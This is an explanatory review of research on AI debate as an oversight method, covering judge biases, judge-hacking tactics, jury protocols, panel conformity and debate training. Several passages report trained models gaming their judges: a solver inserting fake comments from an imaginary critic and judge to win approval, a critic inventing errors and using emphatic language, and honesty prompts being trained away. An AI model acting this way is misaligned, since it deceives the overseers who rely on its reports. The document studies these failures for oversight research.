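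- The change in accuracy was about 19 points better with debate, with an interval from about 2 to 36. This favours debate, but the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve.

The false general belief was also more common in the debate group, where half held it, than in the consultancy group, where 32 of the 80 people (40%) did. A larger experiment that assigned people to the two protocols within each belief group would give a clearer answer.

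To stop debaters from drifting towards the same position, Carro and colleagues required each one to argue in line with the matching general statement. This rule may have made the false side easier to defeat. In one debate, the honest side points out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and the dishonest side has to reply that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. A dishonest debater who could choose any argument would probably not deny that Concorde existed.

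Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. After the debate about the ban, for instance, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who were asked about the claim they had read about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. The evidence for that is weak, because 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points.

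People who were confident after reading a debate were right somewhat more often. Of everyone who read a debate and answered its question, including those who would later discuss it in panels, 61% were right. Among the 28% who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right. An overseer could send less confident verdicts for further checking, but a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

### AI judges with an assigned belief

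AI models know many of the facts in these debates, so they seldom start with a false belief about them. Carro and colleagues therefore wrote either the true or the false general belief into the judge's instructions. They also tested each model without an assigned belief. The table shows accuracy before and after the debates.

| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief assigned | False belief assigned |
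|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it had been assigned. Its shifts in the table are too small to be significant, but they were larger when the final question was about a different claim on the same topic. In that case, its accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.5% with the true belief and fell from 14.6% to 5.6% with the false one. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern much more strongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o became more accurate with either belief, though even Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong four times out of five when it had the false one.

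These effects don't show up in overall averages. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy across both beliefs barely changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%, because the two shifts cancelled out. Without an assigned belief, GPT-4o and the two Gemini models showed no significant change.

A single adviser had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. The model's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when its belief was false. An adviser who is right half of the time moves the accuracy of any judge who listens towards 50%, whatever the judge believed at first. In a debate, one side always argues for the judge's belief, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 mostly chose that side.

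### Bias or obedience?

When assigned a false belief, these two models look like the biased judge in the invented example, because they moved away from the truth after receiving both cases. But instructing a model to hold a belief may not give it anything like a human prior. The prompt instructed the judge to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, and also to revise that perspective if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these two demands may conflict, and that the results may partly reflect how models follow instructions. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to the instruction to revise its perspective than GPT-5.2 did.

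GPT-5.2's results suggest that it was obeying the instruction to hold a belief. Without an assigned belief, it judged 90.4% of the debates correctly, so it could usually tell which side was right. A person who sincerely believes that quantum computers don't exist lacks that knowledge.

The debates may also have made the instruction easier to obey. Before a debate, a judge told to believe that supersonic aircraft don't exist had to work out which statement fitted that belief. During the debate, one side argued that such aircraft don't exist, so the judge only had to pick that side. This would produce the shift seen in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 even if the belief didn't bias how they weighed the evidence.

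Every model with an assigned belief reported less confidence after the debates, even when its answers had moved closer to that belief. A judge that had become more convinced should have reported more confidence, but it isn't clear how well a model's stated confidence reflects how convinced it is, so the drop doesn't resolve the question.

Carro and colleagues also tried to create beliefs without stating them. In three small open-weight models, they shifted the internal activations toward those the model produces when playing a certain character. One character had a lifelong fear of flying and thought scientific announcements were overhyped. On its own, this method worked badly. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B chose the false statement only 34% and 37% of the time before the debate, even with characters meant to make them believe it. In Gemma-3-4B, even well-informed characters, which should have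 left the model's knowledge intact, reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 61.5%.

As judges, the small models favoured whichever case came first. Gemma's accuracy without an assigned belief fell to 47.5%, which is the average of 67.7% when the true case came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama's accuracy was 83.3% and 42.4%, respectively. Much of the accuracy these judges lost in debate was therefore due to the order of the arguments and had little to do with prior beliefs.

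Rahman and colleagues gave each GPT-4o judge a persona made up of one human participant's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. These judges were right after 78.5% of the debates when the debaters also knew the persona, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Half of the participants were sceptics, so it is surprising that copying their beliefs made the judge more accurate. The personas did not make the AI's verdicts after debates more like the participants' own, as the two agreed 66.1% of the time with personas and 67.9% without. An overseer who wants to know how people with strong opinions will judge a debate still has to ask them.

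### Do language models look for evidence against their own guesses?

A model can also form a belief while working on a problem and then protect it. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), Jhaveri and colleagues tested this with a version of Wason's number puzzle, in which the player tests triples of numbers to discover a hidden rule. The starting numbers always fit at least three other rules. The model states its current guess at the rule before each test and has up to 45 rounds.

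The researchers tested eleven set-ups on 80 games each. Three Qwen3 models count as two set-ups each because they played both with and without a thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering. Each set-up's score is the number of proposed tests that should fail if the model's current guess is right, divided by the number that should pass. Equal numbers of both give a score of 1.

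Without help, all eleven set-ups scored below 1, from 0.14 to 0.72, so they chose mostly tests that their guesses would pass. They found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those with higher scores tended to find it more often.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people with the same puzzle.

- **Think in opposites** tells the model to pick one property of its last three numbers and propose numbers with the opposite property. After 8, 10, 12, for example, it might try a decreasing series.
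- **Dual goal** asks the model to find two rules, named DAX and MED, which cover the numbers that fit the hidden rule and those that don't. The feedback is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no, so a failed test becomes an example of the second rule.

These are simple averages of the results for each set-up.

| | No help | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule found, six set-ups with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
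| Rule found, five set-ups without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Ratio of tests, with thinking | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Ratio of tests, without thinking | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The paper's headline result is an average rise from 42% to 56%, which matches the six set-ups with thinking, where both prompts clearly worked. In the set-ups without thinking, the first prompt helped slightly and the second did some harm, perhaps because models that answer immediately struggled to keep track of two rules.

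Biased testing is only part of why models fail to find the rule. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games instead of 33%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A test that fits the model's guess can also show that the guess is wrong. If a model guesses "any increasing numbers" and the real rule is "even numbers going up by two", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but breaks the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues accept this but note that their hidden rules were generally broad, which makes such tests less useful.

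They also trained two Qwen3 models on tests the same models had proposed under the opposites prompt. The trained models did about as well without the prompt as the originals did with it. Training also improved the models' performance on a different puzzle, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine, but by less than adapting the prompt to that puzzle did.

The training also had some effect on mathematics. Models attempted competition problems and had up to five more tries after being told that an answer was wrong. After the training, the smaller model eventually solved 60% of one set, up from 33%, and 40% of a harder set, up from 30%. The larger model's gains were not significant.

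These games measure how a model chooses evidence, but a judge who only reads a transcript has none to choose. The remedies are more relevant to a judge who can question the debaters. For example, a judge who leans towards the claim that the United States only funded supersonic research could ask the other side to name an airliner that was already flying. Jhaveri and colleagues did not test this use, and it calls for some caution because Xiao and Yu's search agents sometimes became less accurate when told to look for contrary evidence.

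## Arguments that exploit a judge's biases, and panels as a remedy

Debaters can also exploit a judge's biases. Debate rules often forbid inventing evidence, but they seldom forbid a long speech, technical vocabulary or a selective reading of the question. If such a tactic wins votes regardless of who is right, a debater can benefit from it without breaking a rule. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning a verdict through a judge's systematic errors rather than by being right.

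A flawed argument can win even when its flaw is in plain view. Kenton and colleagues read 24 transcripts from their 2024 experiments in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong side. Twelve were logic problems, and in eleven of these the judge made its own logical error, although the honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The other twelve were questions about common misconceptions. Six of these were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting them to suit its answer. In two more, it got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

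### Four ways to argue about a detective story

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tactics work on people. Two AI debaters argued about who committed the crime in a short detective story. One accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had suspected most. Each side presented facts, then made its accusation, then gave a rebuttal. Both debaters had the whole story, which the judges had not read, and could interpret the evidence but not invent any.

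The researchers then had the AI rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- **Anchoring** changes where earlier information reappears, so that the judge sticks to a first impression.
- **Fallacies** add faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon** uses technical or legal-sounding language that adds no substance.
- **Length** makes the speeches longer and adds one more supporting reason.

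Each of four stories had one unaltered debate and sixteen altered ones, with two versions of each of the four tactics on each side, making 68 debates. The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for picking the real culprit.

| Tactic | Shift towards the side using it (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
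| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The shift is half the difference between a side's share of the verdicts when it uses the tactic and its share when its opponent does. If two debaters were evenly matched, the one using the tactic would therefore win about 59% of the time, and giving the tactic to the other side instead would change each side's share by about 17 points.

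Only the combined effect was significant. The four estimates are close together, and a test found no significant difference between them, so the experiment gives an overseer no reason to guard against long speeches more than against jargon.

### Why a live debate might go differently

Liu and colleagues kept the opponent's speeches the same in every version, so the opponent never replied to the altered argument. This matters most for the fallacies, because debate is supposed to let an opponent correct them. If one side claims that only the cook or the gardener could have committed the crime, a live opponent can point out that someone else could have come in through an unlocked window.

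Also, only one side used the tactics. A move from 50% to 58.6% is about 0.35 in log-odds, slightly less than the truth advantage of 0.4 in the invented rotation example. If only the dishonest debater used the tactic, it would offset most of that advantage. If both used it equally well, the effects would cancel and the truth would still tend to win, though the judge would be rewarding both debaters for their style.

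Liu and colleagues had six AI models judge each altered debate, and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the altered side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure the effect of an average long or jargon-filled speech. But training also favours speeches that win, so a trained debater's arguments might well be selected in much the same way.

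Some of the effect may be a response to content rather than bias, because the longer speeches contained an extra reason that judges may have found convincing.

The experiment's biggest omission is a single-adviser condition. The tactics worked in a debate, but they might work even better on a judge who hears no opponent, and debate would then still be the safer choice. This experiment can't support the full claim in the paper's title.

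Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias because it is hard to manipulate through text alone, and they did not tailor arguments to individual judges. A debater that knew what a judge believed could choose arguments that fit those beliefs, so the experiment may not cover the easiest bias to exploit.

### Did the judges notice?

After giving their verdicts, 30% of the judges who had read an altered debate correctly identified the altered side. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the tactic may have protected them, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been more willing to call it biased. Only 11% correctly named the tactic.

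Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist covering the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments, but they have not tested one. The difference in accuracy may have arisen because physical evidence was more useful in the easier stories. Differences between stories could also explain why judges were more accurate when the true side spoke first (63% against 41%), because the speaking order never varied within a story.

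### How a few predictable errors can decide many debates

If a judge's errors are random, asking the judge several times and taking the most common answer will remove most of them. But a systematic error recurs whenever the same question comes up, and debaters can influence which questions come up.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines this problem for debates that narrow a large claim down to a small question for a human judge. Suppose the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction $\epsilon$ of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The judge's error rate might be small on the questions people normally face and much larger on those that trained debaters steer towards.

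Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Say a judge is wrong about 5% of small claims, scattered at random. Blue wants to defend a false answer and can build the argument in 50 ways, each with the falsehood in a different small claim. Red will find the false claim every time, but blue still wins if the judge accepts it. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the 50 is

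$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

A dishonest red side can similarly defeat a correct 50-step argument by finding one true step that the judge will reject. A judge who is 95% accurate on ordinary questions could therefore decide most debates wrongly when debaters know which questions the judge gets wrong.

UK AISI proposes a protocol in which Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, may overrule the judge on a limited share of questions:

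1. Before the debate, the organisers save a copy of Bob that can say whether it would reject the judge's answer to a given question.
2. They try the copy on a sample of questions to check that it rejects no more than a fraction $\epsilon$.
3. Alice and Bob debate. If they reach a question that the copy would reject, Bob sets the answer himself.

When both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size. This requirement is similar to, but stricter than, the stability condition in prover-estimator debate, which requires an argument to survive small doubts about its parts.

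The proposal has several gaps. The organisers must know what distribution of questions to sample from, and Bob's copy must foresee which answers it will want to reject. One reader objected that any particular dispute involves only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could use his whole allowance on it and defeat even a true claim. Measuring $\epsilon$ is also hard when nobody knows the right answers. Someone suggested in reply raising it until the protocol stops being useful and then lowering it slightly, but this would set the safety margin by what is practical rather than what is safe.

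### Why a diverse jury might help

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) examine the same danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a theoretical paper on debates that repeatedly split a claim into smaller ones. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues that systematic judging errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

If we extend the invented example to a majority vote among three judges whose errors are unrelated, the panel accepts a false claim only when at least two of them are wrong about it.

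| Panel | Claims the majority gets wrong | Chance of an error among 50 claims |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5% | 92% |
| Three judges, unrelated errors | 0.7% | 30% |
| Seven judges, unrelated errors | 0.02% | 1% |
| Any number of judges, identical errors | 5% | 92% |

The diversity of a panel's judges matters more than their number. Voudouris and colleagues also predict the pattern in the last row, where a majority preserves an error its members share, however many judges vote.

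Real AI judges can be close to that last row. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best single judge was 89.55% accurate, and the best of ten three-judge juries was 89.61%. Three judges as accurate as the best one, but with independent errors, would have reached about 97%. The juries gained almost nothing because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

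The way a panel combines its judges' opinions can also create a weakness. *RoPoLL*, by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, shows that when AI judges' scores are pooled by the standard method, one corrupted judge can bias the result without limit. In a majority vote between two answers, a corrupted judge's influence is limited to one vote.

### Combining the verdicts of people

In the same 2026 study, Carro and colleagues tested panels on the claims about unfamiliar science that they had given to single judges. They simulated human panels by combining answers that individuals had already given. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% afterwards. When more confident people's votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

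The gains of nearly 20 points make voting look more powerful than it was. The people who supplied the votes were individually right about 47% of the time before the debates and 61% afterwards. If each of three voters is right with probability $p$ and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

$$p^2(3-2p).$$

This gives 46% when $p$ is 0.47 and 66% when $p$ is 0.61, close to what Carro and colleagues found. Voting makes a group slightly less accurate when its members are usually wrong and more accurate when they are usually right, so it lowered accuracy before the debates and raised it afterwards. Most of the improvement came from the debates. Plain voting added about one point to the individuals' final accuracy, and weighted voting added about four.

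The advantage of weighting is also uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 72 groups, and if that was the sample size, weighted voting got only two more groups right than plain voting.

Discussing the debate did not improve people's accuracy further. In another condition, groups of two to four people read a debate, answered individually and then discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, but this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. After the discussion, their accuracy was 62.2%.

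Other participants discussed the debate with two AI models. Their accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but neither change was significant. Carro and colleagues assigned each model one of the two statements to defend, so the discussion was more like a second debate than a meeting of jurors with their own opinions. The result therefore provides little evidence about juries that combine people with independent AI judges.

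### Panels of AI judges

For the AI panels, Carro and colleagues again wrote a true or false general belief into each judge's instructions. Panels had three or seven judges, with one more judge assigned one belief than the other. Two panels judged each debate, one where most judges had been assigned the true belief and one where most had been assigned the false belief. If every judge had voted according to its assigned belief, the panels would have reached the right answer about half the time.

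Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. For mixed panels, the researchers drew the judges from five models and gave them different ages, backgrounds and other personal traits. The table shows the final accuracy of the group's decision, except in the two discussion rows without forced consensus, which show the final accuracy of individual judges.

| Panel and method | Three judges | Seven judges |
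|---|---|---|
| Copies, plain vote | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Copies, weighted vote | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Copies, discussion | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Copies, forced consensus | 44.0% | Not tested |
| Mixed models, discussion | 63.1% | 64.3% |

Adding four judges made no significant difference in any row. The weighted-voting panels had scored 63.1% before they read the debates, so their 62.1% afterwards is not an exception.

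Forcing the judges to reach a consensus reduced accuracy the most. After the debate, the majority was right in 49.0% of cases, but this fell to 44.0% once the judges had to agree. Nearly all of the loss came from panels in which most judges held the true belief, where accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 81.9%. Panels with a false-belief majority hardly improved.

Discussion raised the larger mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of the corresponding panels of copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. With three judges, the difference was in the same direction but was not significant. The mixed panels were already more accurate before the debates, so discussion explains only part of the 16-point gap in the last column. Because the judges differed in both model and personal traits, the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped.

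These results only partly test the jury proposal. Carro and colleagues had copies of a model vote and had different models hold discussions, but they never had different models vote independently, which should work best in theory. Their debaters also defended assigned statements rather than searching for claims that would fool the panel. A jury that does well on these debates might still have a shared blind spot that a debater searching for one could find.

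### Conformity

Discussion among copies went badly partly because judges in the minority tended to give in. In panels of three copies, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer during an ordinary discussion, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges and 5.1% of majority judges changed their answer.

Giving in to a majority can be sensible, because two equally good judges independently reaching the same answer is some evidence against a third judge's different answer. Agreement between copies of one model is much weaker evidence, because the copies are likely to make the same mistakes. The instructions also determined the majority in these panels, so its size was not evidence of which answer was correct.

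Carro and colleagues then compared minority judges who held the right answer with those who held the wrong one.

| Panel | Gave up the right answer | Gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels made up of copies of the same model, judges with the right answer gave in more often than judges with the wrong one. This happened in the three-judge panels even though the judges with the right answer had reported slightly more confidence. In mixed panels, judges with the wrong answer gave in more often. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judges are all alike.

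The evidence for that is weak. The difference between copies and mixed panels was significant with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21). Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that the copies with the wrong answer may have followed their instructions more strictly, which is different from having a more persuasive case.

### When discussion amplifies a shared bias

Conformity can also turn a slight preference into a near-unanimous one. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Let $m$ be the group's average position, which is +1 if everyone chooses one answer and −1 if everyone chooses the other. In each round,

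$$m_{\text{next}} = \tanh\left(\frac{Jm + h}{T}\right),$$

where $h$ is each member's own bias, $J$ is the pull of the group and $T$ is the randomness in the members' choices. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

With a small bias of $h = 0.05$ and $T = 1$, 52.5% of members choose the favoured answer when there is no pull from the group ($J = 0$). The share settles at about 55% when $J = 0.5$ and about 94% when $J = 1.5$, although no member has become more biased. The jump comes once $J$ is larger than $T$, and it is more gradual in small groups.

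Okawa tested this by having groups of six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both now old models, judge pairs of answers written by the same two models. With little randomness, the group's preference for its own model's answers became a consensus within a round or two, and the group's verdicts agreed less with human ratings. More randomness or a mix of different kinds of members made the groups more resistant.

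Experiments in 2025 examined four biases in AI evaluators: favouring an answer because of its position, its length, its visible reasoning or its popularity with others. When the evaluators debated each other, these biases rose sharply after the first exchange and stayed high in later rounds.

Discussion can lower accuracy too. In the *SLMJury* tests, no group of judges that debated among themselves beat its strongest member, and the best groups of each type fell short by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. Those tests used one discussion format and yes-or-no verdicts, so other formats may do better. An overseer who still wants a discussion can record each judge's vote beforehand to see where the judges disagreed. On questions with known answers, comparing those votes with the final verdict will show whether the discussion helped.

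## What happens to the roles when debaters are trained to win

Training debaters on a judge's verdicts makes the tactics that win more common. A trick that rarely appears in an untrained model's debates can become a trained model's usual approach.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a model's ordinary solutions, but one solution in a thousand contains a phrase that raises the acceptance rate to 95%, whether or not the solution is right. If each round of training makes both kinds of solution more or less common in proportion to their acceptance rates, the odds that a solution contains the phrase after $n$ rounds are

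$$\frac{1}{999} \times \left(\frac{0.95}{0.70}\right)^n.$$

The phrase appears in most solutions after 23 rounds and in more than 99% after 40, although the judge is no worse at assessing ordinary solutions than before.

In a post about their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in that source unless something prevents it. An opponent might prevent this by pointing out when a phrase is empty, but the opponent also learns from the judge's verdicts and may find tricks of its own.

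### Trained debaters and trained advisers

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes the first training experiment that made a judge more accurate. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater defended an assigned answer in two speeches. The model wrote two versions of each speech, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from both. Training then favoured the version that left the judge more confident in that debater's answer.

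The researchers trained a second model in a similar way to act as a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts. Without this fine-tuning, the judge had agreed with the adviser 72% of the time.

| | Debater | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Success before and after training | Won 31% → 67% of debates against other versions | Convinced the judge 36% → 50% of the time |
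| Effect of training on the judge's accuracy | Up 4 percentage points | No clear change |
| Words quoted from the story | Up 96% | Down 70% (barely significant) |
| Correlation between success with this judge and with GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.51 |

Both models became more persuasive, but only the debater became more useful to the judge. By the end of training, 98% of the text that the adviser quoted in its second speech was text it had already quoted in its first. The low correlation in the last row suggests that the adviser had learned what worked on one judge, while the debater's methods also worked on a judge it hadn't encountered in training.

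Rebuttals don't seem to explain the difference, because judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply. The researchers suggest that the opponent matters during training, because a repetitive speech looks weaker beside one full of evidence. If repetition persuades the judge equally well of true and false claims, rewarding it doesn't make the judge more accurate.

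The debater's extra quotations also showed the judge more of a text it couldn't otherwise read. The experiment therefore can't show whether training would help a judge that has all the information but reasons less well than the debaters.

### One model as both solver and critic

Kenton and colleagues tested that case at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Alice wrote a solution, Bob wrote a critique, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge by voting eight times on Alice's answer. The judge stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. Alice could solve slightly fewer at first but soon overtook it.

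If Alice gets six of the eight votes, her reward is $r = 0.75$ and Bob's is $1 - r = 0.25$. If Bob had written a different critique of the same solution and Alice had got only two votes, she would have earned 0.25 and Bob 0.75. The correct answer plays no part in these rewards, so training makes the second kind of critique more likely whether or not Alice is right. The designers want this if her answer is wrong, but if it is right, Bob has earned a higher reward by misleading the judge.

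Alice and Bob are the same model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family, with different prompts. For each problem, the training procedure picks one turn at random and keeps any earlier turns fixed. The model writes several responses for that turn, and the debate continues from each response to a verdict. Picking Bob's turn produces several critiques of the same solution, while picking Alice's produces several solutions, each with its own critique. About half of each batch trains the model as Alice and half as Bob, and both halves update the same weights.

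This kind of role rotation doesn't remove advantages built into a role. Bob always sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any objection he might make. Because the roles share weights, learning one may also interfere with learning the other, but separate weights would double the memory needed.

### Higher accuracy and a more reliable judge

Debate reached a higher peak accuracy, closing about 45% of the gap to training on correct answers. The judge also stayed reliable for much longer than when Alice trained alone.

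| Training method | Peak accuracy on test problems | Judge's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, with the AI judge | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Alice and Bob, with the AI judge | 74.7% | Held up for much longer |
| Alice alone, with correct answers | 77.3% | No AI judge |

Reliability is the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers. When Alice trained alone, her accuracy peaked and then fell while her reward kept rising. When she trained with Bob, her accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through and stayed there.

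That stability probably matters more than the two extra points. Developers would use an AI judge mainly for tasks without known answers, where they couldn't see accuracy peak and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also trained more slowly, because they used a quarter of the learning rate (to keep training stable) and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could itself delay the exploitation of the judge. Training Alice alone at the lower rate would show how much of the benefit came from Bob.

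### What Alice learned without a critic

When Alice trained alone, she learned to add comments to her solutions in which she impersonated the judge or Bob. Roughly 90% of her solutions contained such comments about 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Over the same training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile one at a time during the day, and the secretary types from the top whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. How many typing orders are possible after lunch? Alice assumed that letter 9 would always come next, followed by whichever of the first seven letters were left, which gives $2^7 = 128$ orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven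 letters are left, there are $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9, so the right answer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704.$$

Alice's solution included an imaginary Bob who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who found the logic sound. The real judge repeated Alice's reasoning and voted for 128.

Such tricks seem easier to learn than mathematics. With only a fifth of the training problems, the model that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap in reward between new and familiar problems grew much less for the model that learned from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

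Two simpler remedies did worse than leaving Alice alone with the judge. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster exploitation, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy.

With Bob present, Alice stopped impersonating people but still took shortcuts. In one debate, she had to find the minimum of an expression and answered with the lowest value that one necessary condition allowed. Bob objected, in under 100 words, that no numbers satisfying the problem could reach that value. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In another debate, Alice was right, but Bob accused her of contradicting herself. The judge checked her derivation again and dismissed the objection.

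### How the critic came to win almost every time

The debates worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Human judges may also favour long arguments.

A critic (Bob) who always wins is useless for training, even if the solver (Alice) tries hard. Alice learns from differences in reward between her solutions. If Bob can convince the judge to reject right and wrong answers alike, all her answers earn close to zero and she learns little about which to prefer.

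The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that increased for each extra word. The limit applied only to what the judge could see, so Bob could still reason privately at any length. Training went similarly under all three limits. At 150 words, Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, but Alice stayed accurate.

The limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle mistake, so the judge may miss it. It also addresses only one of the judge's weaknesses. Bob still wrote in capitals about catastrophic flaws and demanded that the judge rule against Alice. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them.

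### Telling the critic to be honest

The experiment also compared two descriptions of Bob's role. Under the "Honest Broker" prompt, Bob's first duty was to the truth, and he had to confirm a correct solution. Under the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, he had to give the strongest possible evidence against Alice's solution. If he found no error, he had to point the judge to the part most worth checking, without calling the solution correct.

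After training, Bob behaved the same way under both prompts. He sometimes identified steps that Alice had skipped and sometimes quibbled about the problem's wording, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Under the $1-r$ rule, an honest critic who confirms a correct solution gets almost no reward, so training removed the honesty he had been prompted to show.

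This comparison comes from reading transcripts, and only one of the four pooled debate runs used a different prompt. But further tests with deliberately bad prompts support the same conclusion. When the prompt told Alice to give a convincing wrong answer, she did so at first, and once wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. Training then raised her accuracy to about the same peak as with the normal prompt, because correct solutions won more votes.

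Another prompt instructed Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Facing a weakened judge, he invented arithmetic errors in Alice's work throughout training. The $1-r$ rule rewards inventing errors, so training did not discourage it. A designer who wants an honest critic therefore can't rely on a prompt alone and has to reward honesty.

Doing that is difficult, even with the correct answers available. In a separate test, the researchers kept Alice fixed and rewarded Bob for classifying her solutions correctly, which he learned to do. They then rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, and he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because it tended to stick to its initial verdict.

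Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest Bob as part of the design, comparing him to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer. However, Alice and Bob share weights, so the model that answers users has also learned to bluff as Bob. The researchers measured whether Alice's answers were correct and left the effects of debate training on deception to future work.

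### A weaker judge and an extra rebuttal

The researchers tested whether a weaker judge needs a longer debate. They weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words, and compared three formats: Alice alone, Alice and Bob, and a longer debate in which Alice also answers Bob's critique.

The judge remained most reliable in the longest format and least reliable with Alice alone, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal made Alice almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal didn't help the normal judge, which fits earlier findings that most of a debate's benefit comes from the first critique.

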